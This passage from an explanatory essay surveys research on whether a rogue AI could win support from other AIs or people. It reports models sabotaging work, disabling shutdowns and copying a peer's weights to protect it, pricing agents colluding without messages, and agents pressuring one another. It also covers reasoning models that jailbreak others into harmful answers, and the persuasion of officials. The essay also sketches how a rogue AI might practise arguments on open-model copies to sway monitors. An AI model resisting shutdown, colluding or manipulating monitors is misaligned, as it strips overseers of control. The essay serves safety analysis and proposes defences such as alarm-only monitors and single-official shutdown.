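Researchers have also tested directly whether AIs will protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter, Crispino and colleagues gave seven leading models office-like tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. They described each model's past dealings with the other model but never asked it to protect that model. Some models introduced errors into their work, changed settings to prevent the shutdown, or copied the other model's weights to safety. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown about 15% of the time when the other model had been uncooperative, and almost always when it had been cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more inclined to object openly and try to change the user's mind.

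The threatened models had done nothing terrible, so protecting them is different from protecting an AI that is attacking a power grid. The tested models may also have been imitating familiar stories about robots. But the large effect of past cooperation is worrying, because a rogue AI could spend months helping the systems that might later have to shut it down.

AIs can also cooperate without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing companies in a simulated market over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to earn as much as possible in the long run, and they could see each other's past prices but couldn't talk. Both ended up charging more than competing companies normally would, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged.

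The higher profits went to the agents' own employers, so the agents weren't betraying the people who ran them. But the result does show that cutting off communication may not prevent AIs from cooperating. Coordinating a takeover without communicating would be harder than coordinating a price, because the pricing agents had 300 chances to learn how the other would respond, while AIs planning a single surprise attack would have none.

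### Talking an AI out of its rules

A rogue that can't count on other AIs' sympathy might still persuade them. The agents in July pressured each other a good deal. One agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had little left to lose and that the results would "save hundreds" of others. The reluctant agent seems to have given in, although METR couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment. A different agent ended a run early, with a very large budget left, after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

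Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested this kind of persuasion more systematically in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They told four AI models to talk nine others into answering 70 harmful requests. The four planned and held the conversations without human help. For 97% of the requests, at least one pair of models produced a seriously harmful answer. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers to 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to about 3%.

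The overall figure overstates how weak most of the targets were, since one success among many pairs was enough to count. But one success can be very valuable to a rogue AI, because an argument that persuades one copy of a model will probably work on its other copies. The rogue could practice in private on a copy of an open model, then approach every defender that uses that model. If defenders rely on several models, the rogue has to find several arguments. Defenders can also let monitors raise alarms but not cancel them, so that a persuaded monitor does less harm.

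These models were all available by 2025, and developers have since had time to improve both the persuaders and the targets. The experiment measured whether models would write harmful text, and persuading a model to stop doing its job during an emergency might be easier or harder.

### Persuading the people in charge

The rogue could bypass the other AIs and try to persuade the people who direct them. Christiano listed persuasion among the ways humans could lose to an unaligned AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

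Giving money to a charity is a much smaller decision than leaving a suspected rogue AI switched on. Officials in a crisis would also have colleagues, advisers and a strong reason to distrust the AI. But the rogue might only need to make them unsure of its guilt for a few days, perhaps by accusing the AI that had reported it. Karnofsky compares people in this position to an eight-year-old who asks one adult to check whether another is lying, then has to decide which one to believe.

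Aligned AIs could use the same persuasive skill to explain the danger, and they would have the advantage of real evidence. People could verify some of it without trusting either side, for example by checking whether a server was sending data to an address unrelated to its function.

How much the rogue can achieve by persuasion also depends on how many people must agree to shut it down. Suppose three officials make the decision, and the rogue has an independent 50% chance of persuading each of them. If all three must agree to switch it off, the rogue has to persuade only one, and its chance of staying on is 87.5%. If any one of them can switch it off, it has to persuade all three, and its chance falls to 12.5%. The second rule would lead to more mistaken shutdowns, but the officials could reverse those the next day.
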